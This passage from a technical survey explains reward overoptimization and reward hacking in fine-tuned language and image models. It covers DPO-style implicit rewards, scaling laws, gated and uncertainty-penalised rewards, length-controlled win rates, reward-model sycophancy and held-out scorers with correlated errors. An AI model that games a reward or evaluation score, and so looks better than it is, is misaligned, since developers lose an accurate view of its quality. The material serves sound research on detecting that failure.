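Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. It might seem that such a model has no nominal reward to overoptimize. The reward is still there, though, in a different form. The formula for the ideal fine-tuned model, rearranged and with $\lambda$ as the strength of the KL penalty, gives

$$r(x) = \lambda \log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

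The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when you compare two of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until this implicit reward predicts which of two responses people preferred. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use different losses. IPO's loss targets a fixed margin between the preferred response and the other one, while SLiC's stops pushing them apart once the margin is wide enough.

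Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three on summaries of Reddit posts. They used three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven penalty strengths. In place of the gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's summary with the human-written one from the dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model won.

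As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold score had in the earlier experiment. The 1-billion-parameter models got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With a weak penalty, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the training data, and training on the rest made the model worse. Similar patterns appeared with another language model and another preference dataset.

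The win rates also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve without favouring either formula.

The training statistics were not useful for detecting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward classified preferences had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size, and the training loss was no more informative.

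Part of the reason is that preference data constrain the model so little. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. Suppose the model initially gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss here depends only on the probability of A relative to B, so a model that gives each of them a probability of one half has the lowest possible loss. So does a model that gives each of them one in a million and nearly all the rest to C, whether C is excellent or gibberish.

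Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization. Models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer responses, so Rafailov and colleagues also trained some with a length correction. This changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but win rates still rose and then fell as the divergence increased.

### More preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but the coefficients did not change with the amount of data in any clean way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing law. If a nominal reward learns from $M$ comparisons and optimization may use a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in genuine reward grows roughly as

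$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The argument treats the genuine rewards of the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A KL limit of $K$ then caps the average gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever the quality of the nominal reward. The data impose a second cap. Comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. Even someone who knew exactly which of those was best could gain no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$, which bounds the average maximum of $2M$ normal draws. (This assumes that every response could answer every prompt. If only a fraction could, the cap is lower.)

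This second cap rises slowly with more data. It is about $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and about $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow in proportion to $\log M$. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the law, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained nominal reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they ran best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest nominal model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$.

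The evidence is therefore strong against growth as fast as $\sqrt{M}$, but weaker for the exact formula. Each fit used only ten reward models, and $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ have similar shapes over this range. A curve in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the same data. The statistical test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger models but could not distinguish the two curves for the smallest.

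The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were always consistent, which is unrealistic because people often contradict themselves. Aouad and colleagues also tried choosing the labels at random, with the better answer only more likely to win, which changed about a third of them. The peaks still followed the curve, though less closely. Aouad and colleagues also fitted a single curve from 600 comparisons upwards, whereas Gao and colleagues had seen hardly any learning below about 2,000.

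The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. In the theory, the nominal reward is the best possible estimate from the available comparisons. Its average over the chosen responses equals their average genuine reward, so further optimization can stop raising the genuine reward but can't lower it. Real reward models have no such guarantee, and describing the decline still requires Gao and colleagues' curves. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find each peak. A developer without a gold model could use the law to plan how much data to collect, but still wouldn't know how many samples to draw.

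### Can a model stand in for the truth?

The gold reward in these language-model experiments is itself a model and can be wrong. In the 2022 experiment, the gold and nominal rewards were both GPT-3 models, and the nominal model was trained on the gold model's labels. If both make the same mistake, the gold score can't reveal it. The gold model appears to have misjudged the riddle. It gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, though most people would say the sponge is the right answer.

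It helps to separate two errors. Let $g$ be the gold score, and suppose it differs from what people really want by $b$, while the nominal reward differs from the gold score by $e$:

$$g(x) = r^\star(x) + b(x), \qquad r(x) = g(x) + e(x).$$

The experiment measures $e$, but the full error in the nominal reward is $b + e$. Suppose the gold model overrates long answers. The nominal reward is trained on its labels and learns to overrate them too, so optimization makes the answers longer and both scores rise. The experiment doesn't detect the growth in $b$, so it understates the damage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intended, and they add that correlations between reward models may keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

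A shared blind spot therefore makes the nominal reward look better than it is, but it can't by itself explain why the gold score fell while the nominal score rose. The gold score could have fallen because the gold model scored the optimised answers too low, since they were unlike anything in its training data. In that case, the fall wouldn't necessarily mean that the answers got worse.

The basic finding still holds despite this objection. In the experiment, the gold score is the target by definition, and optimising a learned copy of it eventually lowered the model's gold score. This happened even though the copy was trained on 90,000 perfectly consistent labels and came from the same model family, which should make the gold score easier to copy than human judgements. The DNA task, which used measured binding as the genuine reward, also produced a large gap. Rafailov and colleagues found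 a similar hump using GPT-4 as the judge, although it had no part in producing their training labels. Aouad and colleagues took their gold and nominal models from different families, Llama and Qwen, so their result on data does not depend on the models sharing a family. However, none of the language experiments used fresh human judgements, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against their rewards.

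The specific numbers are less reliable because the coefficients, and therefore the KL divergence at peak gold reward, depend on the gold model used. A developer can't take a safe KL limit from one of these papers and apply it to a model that people will judge.

Close comparisons between methods are the least reliable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives an example. Its gold model is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes to judge stories, and it agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on pairs it had not trained on. Smaller Qwen3 models learned from its verdicts and then served as nominal rewards. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, models trained with the immediate judges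 reached a higher peak gold rating.

Like the immediate judges, the gold model gives its verdict straight away, and it was trained by the same method. The immediate judges' advantage might therefore come from quirks they share with the gold model, although shared quirks should also have made them agree with it more on the existing stories, and they agreed less. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive. Their ranking may also hold for human readers, but so far the evidence for it comes from one gold model.

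## How is a modified reward built?

A developer builds a modified reward by finding a way to detect or measure a known fault in an existing score, then adjusting the score accordingly. For example, the LAION aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt as input. Uehara and colleagues corrected this fault with a validity gate, a yes-or-no test that an image must pass before its aesthetic score counts.

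### An aesthetic score with a gate

In their image experiment, fine-tuning maximised a small learned reward, a four-layer network on top of CLIP. The researchers trained this network on 255,490 photographs from AVA, a collection of images with aesthetic ratings, but replaced those ratings with the LAION predictor's scores. The LAION predictor therefore served as the gold reward model, and the learned reward was an imperfect copy of it. The researchers deliberately gave the copy fewer and smaller layers than the LAION predictor, because in most applications nobody can fit the genuine reward perfectly.

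The gated score is the LAION score with a correction. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, looks at each generated picture and answers yes or no to whether it includes what the prompt asked for. If $a(x)$ is the LAION score of image $x$ and $q$ is the prompt, the gated score is

$$s(x,q) = \begin{cases} a(x) & \text{if LLaVA finds } q \text{ in } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

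LLaVA matched human raters on pictures of animals with an F1 score of 1.0, the highest possible.

The gated score can fall for two reasons. The learned reward may have copied the LAION score badly, so the LAION predictor gives the images lower scores. Or the images may still score well but no longer show the right object. Counting the rejected images distinguishes these cases, which the average gated score alone does not.

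Uehara and colleagues generated 400 images from the pre-trained model and 400 from each of four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning run maximised the learned reward with a KL penalty but no uncertainty penalty. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Mean gated score | Invalid images | Mean of valid images | Highest score |
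|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 5.789 | 0 of 400 | 5.79 | 6.990 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.228 | 0 of 400 | 6.23 | 7.193 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.870 | 0 of 400 | 6.87 | 7.602 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.484 | 50 of 400 | 7.41 | 7.944 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.200 | 389 of 400 | 7.27 | 7.620 |

If $v$ is the share of valid images, $m$ is their mean score and $z$ is the score that every invalid image gets, then

$$\text{gated mean} = v\,m + (1-v)\,z.$$

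When $z = 0$, $m$ is the gated mean divided by the valid share. This gives $6.484/0.875 \approx 7.41$ at checkpoint 3 and $0.200/0.0275 \approx 7.27$ at checkpoint 4.

The LAION predictor scored the valid images, those that still showed the right object, about as highly as before. Their scores rose between checkpoints 2 and 3, so the first fall in the gated mean came entirely from invalid images. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the gated mean dropped by 6.28. Lower scores on valid images explain at most 0.12 of that drop, and even this may be noise because only 11 valid images remained.

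The table replaces the LAION scores of invalid images with zeros, so the ungated LAION mean at the last two checkpoints can't be recovered. If those images scored about as well as the valid ones, the ungated mean would have given almost no sign of a problem, even though 97% of the images didn't match their prompts.

### The size of the penalty

Checkpoint 2 has the highest gated mean, but only because an invalid image scores 0. If an invalid image scores $z$ instead, checkpoint 3 has a mean of $6.484 + 0.125z$, which exceeds checkpoint 2's 6.870 once $z$ is above about 3.1. A developer might reasonably decide that a picture without the dog is as bad as the worst picture from the pre-trained model, which scored 4.67. Checkpoint 3 would then average 7.07, more than checkpoint 2. Checkpoint 4 overtakes checkpoint 2 only if $z$ is above about 6.9, which is too high to be a sensible penalty.

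Giving invalid images a zero is a severe penalty on this scale, since no image from the pre-trained model or the first two checkpoints scored below 4.6. Valid images scored 0.54 points higher on average at checkpoint 3 than at checkpoint 2, while each invalid image lost about 7 points. Checkpoint 3 could therefore have had at most 29 invalid images in 400 and still outscored checkpoint 2. A developer who can discard the failures might accept more than 29, but one whose users see every image might not accept any.

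Scoring invalid images as 0 also makes the result depend on where the scale starts. Without a gate, subtracting 5 from every LAION score lowers all the averages by 5 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if invalid images still get 0 after the subtraction, checkpoint 3 averages 2.11 and checkpoint 2 averages 1.87, which reverses their order. Defining the penalty relative to other scores, such as "as bad as the worst ordinary image", avoids this problem because the penalty shifts with the scale.

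A harsh penalty also makes the average noisier. At checkpoint 3 the scores are either zero or around 7.4, so the standard error of the mean over 400 independent images is about 0.12. The fall of 0.39 from checkpoint 2 is large enough to be real, but with only 50 images the same fall could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing a prompt with near misses

A gate treats a picture with the wrong number of dogs the same as one with no dogs, or misses the mistake altogether, depending on the question. A softer correction is possible if the reward takes the prompt as input. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, score each image against its own prompt and against similar prompts with different meanings. For "a photo of two dogs", these might be "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". With $q_1,\dots,q_k$ as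 the alternatives, the corrected reward is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,q)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,q)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{r(x,q_j)/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the result more sensitive to differences between the scores.

Suppose two images both score 2 for "two dogs", but the first scores 1 for "three dogs" and the second scores 3. With "three dogs" as the only alternative and $\tau = 1$, their corrected rewards are 0.73 and 0.27. The raw reward for "two dogs" is the same for both images, but the corrected reward is lower for the second because it fits "three dogs" better.

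Kim and colleagues tested this on 27,500 images that human annotators had marked as matching the prompt or not. They measured how often a reward ranks a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. PickScore alone did so 76.4% of the time. The correction raised this to 78.0% when a language model wrote the alternative prompts, and combining PickScore with another reward model, ImageReward, raised it to 82.2%. With random prompts as the alternatives, the figure fell to 64.1%, worse than with no correction.

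This method can't fix the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt. An image gets the same score with every alternative prompt, so the formula gives every image the value $1/(k+1)$. Information about how well the image matches the prompt has to come from another model, which is LLaVA in the gated score.

### Subtracting uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty replaces the reward with the lower estimate $r(x) - g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the possible error for output $x$. Unlike gates and near misses, it doesn't require someone to describe what a bad output looks like.

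Uehara and colleagues compute $g$ in two ways. One measures how unfamiliar an output is. The last layer of the reward network turns each output into a list of numbers, and a function $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two such lists are. The penalty is

$$g(x) = c\,\sqrt{k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)},$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the similarities between $x$ and each training example, $\mathbf{K}$ holds those between the training examples themselves, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. Take $k(x,x) = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. An output unlike anything in the training data gets the full penalty $c$. With one identical training example and no other similar ones, the penalty drops to about $0.30c$, and with ten identical examples to about $0.10c$.

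The other way uses the lowest prediction among the resampled reward models, $\min\{r_1(x),\dots,r_M(x)\}$, as the penalised score. Here the number of models determines the strength of the penalty. If their predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of four is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations below it. The image experiment used four models.

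Other methods subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean prediction, as Kim and colleagues do with their combined rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that covers all these ways of combining predictions:

$$\tilde r(x) = -\alpha \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r(x)/\alpha}\right].$$

The average is over plausible values of the reward, such as the predictions of several models, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty. When $\alpha$ is large, $\tilde r$ is close to the mean prediction, and as $\alpha$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest one. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by $2\alpha$. The strength of the KL penalty therefore determines how conservative $\tilde r$ is. A weak penalty lets the fine-tuned model concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs,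 so an overestimate of the reward can do more damage.

Suppose three reward models give an image 7, 7 and 4. The mean is 6, the minimum is 4 and the variance is 2. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives 5.00, the same as the mean minus half the variance. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the formula gives 4.22, but the variance approximation gives 1, far below the lowest score. The approximation therefore works only when the models roughly agree or $\alpha$ is large.

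*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers scores where reward models disagree and where human raters would disagree, estimating the raters' disagreement from simulated feedback. More training data should reduce disagreement between the reward models, but it won't remove real differences in taste between raters.

As a second score, $r - g$ is informative mainly when it rises. Suppose fine-tuning raises the nominal reward from 6 to 7 while the average uncertainty grows from 0.3 to 1.5. The penalised score falls from 5.7 to 5.5. The nominal reward is then no longer enough to conclude that the images improved, though they didn't necessarily get worse, since the genuine reward could be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. Concluding that they improved would require the lower limit after fine-tuning to exceed 6.3, the upper limit before it.

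These limits hold only if $g$ is large wherever the error is large. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a language model that maximises the average score from several reward models soon finds responses that some of them, but not all, score too highly. Disagreement between the reward models exposes those responses, but not the ones that every model scores too highly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that even reward models with different pre-training share some failures.

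### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for chatbots adjusts for answer length. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model being tested. The judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

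Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\theta$ reflects the model's overall quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\psi\gamma_x$ accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The $\tanh$ flattens out, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra words barely change the prediction. The length-controlled win rate is the average of $\sigma(\theta + \psi\gamma_x)$ over the instructions, with $\Delta\ell$ set to 0.

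For example, with $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 1$ and an instruction of neutral difficulty, the judge prefers the model's answer with probability 0.59 if it is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If the lengths are equal, the probability is 0.40, so the judge favors the model's answer only because it is longer.

The correction reduced the range for the baseline model from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real difference was modest ($p = 0.07$). The models that lost the most places were mostly open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward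 longer answers. Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model, for instance, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate from 23% to 29% just by asking for answers of different lengths.

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models this way, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), and the newer benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 has a built-in length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports its results on that benchmark with and without the correction. A length correction hardly matters in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), where the corrected and uncorrected win rates agree within one or two points, perhaps because the source text largely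 determines the translation's length.

But two reasonable corrections for length can give opposite answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* used Haiku as the judge to compare two models, Flash and Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite came out ahead when the comparison used only answers within 25% of the baseline's length, while Flash came out ahead under a logistic adjustment. If a developer reports only one of these corrections, that choice determines which model appears better.

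### Overcorrection and faults that resist correction

A length correction assumes that length has no value of its own. If a longer answer contains a step that the reader needs, the correction removes some of the reward for quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias with school mathematics problems. For each problem, they wrote a short correct answer, a padded correct answer nearly three times as long, and a wrong answer about as long as the short one. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded. An older model favoured the padded answers, as expected. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to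 a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model from the inside. Before the model produces a score, it turns the answer into a list of numbers $h$. They average $h$ over padded answers, subtract the average over short ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents padding, and they remove it:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The reward model then computes its score from $h'$. The same operation works whether the reward model rewards or penalizes padding, so nobody has to choose the sign of the correction.

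They also tested the correction on sets of 64 answers to the same prompt, because best-of-$n$ chooses among such answers. A correction can remove the overall correlation between length and reward but leave one within individual prompts. Across five reward models, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a similar test on mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing a real bias may improve the outputs very little.

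The method failed on sycophancy. The five reward models sided with users who suggested wrong answers between 24% and 63% of the time, on questions the models could otherwise get right. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to side with users who were right. Agreement is harder to correct for than padding, which is a fairly simple property of a text, because agreement is good or bad depending on whether the user is right, and the correction doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

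The LLaVA gate has a similar limit because it checks only whether the requested object is present. A model would pass if it responded to every prompt with the same picture containing all the animals on the prompt list.

### Training on the corrected score

Even if a correction works well as a check, fine-tuning on it makes it the nominal reward, and the optimiser can then exploit any faults that remain in it. The gated score can be optimised with PPO or best-of-$n$, which need only its value, but it is awkward to use with backpropagation because a yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient.

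Those faults can be too rare to notice before fine-tuning. Suppose that, for the prompt "dog", the pre-trained model generates a proper dog with an aesthetic score of 6 in 99.9% of cases. In the other 0.1%, it generates a pattern that contains no dog but scores 8, and LLaVA wrongly classifies it as a dog. A test on 400 images has a 67% chance of containing no such pattern, so LLaVA would probably make no errors on it. Fine-tuning on the gated score with a KL penalty of strength 0.2 multiplies the odds of the pattern by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The ideal fine-tuned model then generates the pattern 96% of the time. The mean gated score rises to almost 8, and LLaVA classifies every image as valid.

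Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit their own length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%. But because the bad answers were all very short, the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal lengths. Limiting the size of the length effect in the regression reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The corrected score alone would have made the truncated answers look much better than they were.

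For the same reason, a developer who trains on a corrected reward needs a different score to check the result. BRAID, the fine-tuning method that Uehara and colleagues propose, maximises the learned reward minus its uncertainty penalty, so this penalised reward is BRAID's nominal reward. They evaluate BRAID with the gated LAION score, which they use to choose checkpoints but not directly in training. LLaVA was not used in training, so its check of whether an image matches the prompt is a fresh test. The aesthetic part is less independent, because the LAION predictor labelled all the images used to train the learned reward. If the predictor scores glowing landscapes too highly, the learned reward probably does too, and a dog in a glowing landscape will also get too high a gated score.

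## How is a held-out reward built, and how independent is it?

A developer builds a held-out reward from something set aside before fine-tuning starts, such as part of the labelled data, another company's reward model or a different laboratory test. Its score is informative only to the extent that its errors are independent of the nominal reward's errors.

### The effect of correlated errors

In the best-of-100 example, the winners had an average genuine reward of 1.77 and an average nominal reward of 3.55, and a second scorer with independent errors gave them 1.77. Now suppose the two scorers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The second scorer's error on an output is then on average $\rho$ times the first scorer's. The first scorer's error averages 1.77 on the winners, so the held-out score averages

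$$1.77 + 1.77\rho = 1.77(1+\rho).$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, the held-out score averages 3.19 on the winners, far above the genuine 1.77. The reward gap is $1.77(1-\rho)$, or about 0.35, which is a fifth of the error in the nominal reward. Adding more scorers of the same kind doesn't help. If 50 scorers each have errors that correlate at 0.8 with the nominal reward's, their average on the winners is still 3.19, because averaging reduces noise but not the error they share with the nominal reward.

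When errors are large and rare, even a weak correlation between the two scorers' errors can hide overoptimization. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs had an error of 10, going from 30 samples to 100 lowered the genuine reward from 1.5 to 1.1. If the second scorer makes the same mistake on half of those outputs, the held-out score instead rises from 2.8 to 4.3. An overlap of about 12%, or an error correlation of about 0.12, is enough to keep the held-out score from falling.

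### Another random seed

The easiest second scorer to build is a copy of the nominal reward model, retrained with a different random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such copies differ. The researchers pre-trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions at each size differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pre-training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

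These models differed little on the usual accuracy test. On human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when scoring summaries chosen by best-of-64 sampling. The reward model that chose the summaries scored them 2.21 points higher than an average summary. Models with the same pre-training but a different fine-tuning seed scored them 1.96 points higher, and models with a different pre-training seed scored them 1.68 points higher.

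The nominal reward therefore overstated the gain by at least 0.53, unless the other models scored the chosen summaries too low. The overstatement is probably larger, because all the models were trained on the same preference data and any fault in those data would raise all three figures.

### Another split of the data

Training the two scorers on separate halves of the labelled data removes one source of shared error, because a mislabelled example in one half can't affect the scorer trained on the other. However, a mistake that the labellers make consistently will appear in both halves.

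Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this design for a language model in 2022, as Eisenstein and colleagues recount. They trained two preference models on non-overlapping halves of their data, fine-tuned a chatbot on one and scored its answers with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. Both preference models were built from language models pre-trained on the same data, so the gap may have been smaller than the real error.

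In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. Their method, DRAKES, fine-tunes a diffusion model by backpropagating through the reward, with a KL penalty. They used the same 700,000 DNA sequences as Uehara and colleagues, along with their activity in HepG2, a human liver cell line. They split the sequences by chromosome and trained a reward model on each half, using the neural network Enformer. They used one model as the nominal reward and the other as the held-out reward.

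Each reward model predicted the other half of the data well, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 between predicted and measured activity. Both models are therefore accurate on natural DNA, but they may still make the same mistakes.

A version of DRAKES without the KL penalty got the highest held-out reward, 6.44, compared with 5.61 for the version with the penalty. Based on other checks, Wang and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised model was overoptimized and that the held-out reward failed to show it. They attribute this to splitting the data by chromosome, because different chromosomes contain many similar regions. Another possible cause is that both reward models started from the same pre-trained Enformer weights. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing pre-trained weights matters, but the DNA experiment can't separate the two explanations.

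### Another developer's reward model

Image researchers can choose from several public reward models that different groups trained on different data. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used them for cross-reward evaluation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic score and scored the images with ImageReward. They also fine-tuned on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and scored with PickScore, and vice versa.

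They plot the evaluation reward against the training reward and interpret a falling or slowly rising curve as overoptimization. Their own methods, TDPO and TDPO-R, estimate a reward for every denoising step instead of only for the finished image. In all three pairings, these methods kept the evaluation reward higher than the reinforcement learning method DDPO and the backpropagation method AlignProp did. DDPO raised the training reward faster but did worse on the evaluation reward when it updated the model 100 times per round of sampling instead of twice. TDPO and TDPO-R also did better on eight animals that were not among the training prompts.

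A slow rise in the held-out score is weak evidence of overoptimization. Two reward models may use different scales, and even in the harmless best-of-100 example the held-out score rises half as fast as the nominal one. A fall is more informative, but it might only mean that the two rewards measure different things. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, while ImageReward takes it into account. A falling ImageReward score therefore shows overoptimization if the developer wants pictures that match their prompts, but not if the developer only wants beautiful pictures. The developer has to decide what the genuine reward includes before looking at the curve, because the curve alone doesn't show which case applies.

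When HPSv2 checks PickScore, a fall in HPSv2 is less likely to come from different aims, since both learn from people's choices between images. However, both are built on the same type of image encoder, OpenCLIP-H, so they are more likely to share errors. Shared errors push both scores up, so a fall in HPSv2 is strong evidence of damage, but a rise is little proof that the images improved. When ImageReward checks the aesthetic score, a rise is better evidence of improvement, but a fall is ambiguous because the two rewards may have different aims.

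The images suggest that different aims are not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared images from each method at an aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp's images all had the same painting style, and DDPO's had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish".

Some of the same researchers later tested a method called SDPO with four rewards (the aesthetic score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore). *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses SDPO to fine-tune SD-Turbo, a model that can make an image in as little as one step. During training, SDPO raised the aesthetic score faster than three other methods. On new prompts such as "Four wolves in the park", it also had the highest score on all four rewards. For images made in eight steps, the aesthetic score was 8.16, compared with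 5.75 before fine-tuning. Each of these scores probably comes from a model fine-tuned on the reward it measures. If so, the test can detect overfitting to the training prompts but not overoptimization.

### Related metrics in machine translation

Translation researchers have many automatic metrics and regular human evaluations, which makes it easier to see what a related second score misses. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies minimum Bayes risk decoding, a relative of best-of-$n$. The developer samples several translations, here 20, and keeps the one that a metric scores highest on average when the others are used as references. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results, with ordinary decoding in the second column. Higher scores are better except for MetricX, which estimates errors.

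| Metric | Ordinary | COMET chooses | BLEURT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

The first five metrics are neural networks, and many have similar training data and architectures. The last two count the words or characters that match a reference translation. If COMET chooses the translations, a developer checking them sees an improvement with xCOMET but a large decline with BLEU. COMET and BLEURT disagree in this table, but in the three other translation directions, each rose when the other chose the translations.

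Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found the same pattern across many metrics. Choosing outputs with a neural metric raised scores on other neural metrics and lowered scores on word-matching metrics. Choosing with a word-matching metric did the reverse.

The dissimilar metrics may also be wrong. In earlier human evaluations that Pombal and colleagues cite, people preferred translations chosen by a quality metric to ordinary ones. The translations therefore probably improved even though BLEU fell, but the neural metrics probably exaggerate the improvement.

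The 2024 WMT competition, an annual contest for translation systems, tested the neural metrics against human judges. One entry, Tower, used COMET to choose its translations. It came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic ranking, which combined versions of MetricX and CometKiwi but not COMET. Human judges did not rank it first in all of them. Ranking with two metrics related to COMET, instead of COMET itself, had therefore not removed the bias.

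Pombal and colleagues also measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking when comparing Tower with other entries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, COMET, which Tower had optimised, scored 0.83. The three other neural metrics scored 0.82, and the word-matching metric chrF, which is the least like COMET, scored only 0.60. No single replacement did better than COMET. A second score needs to be accurate as well as independent, and chrF's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its independence.

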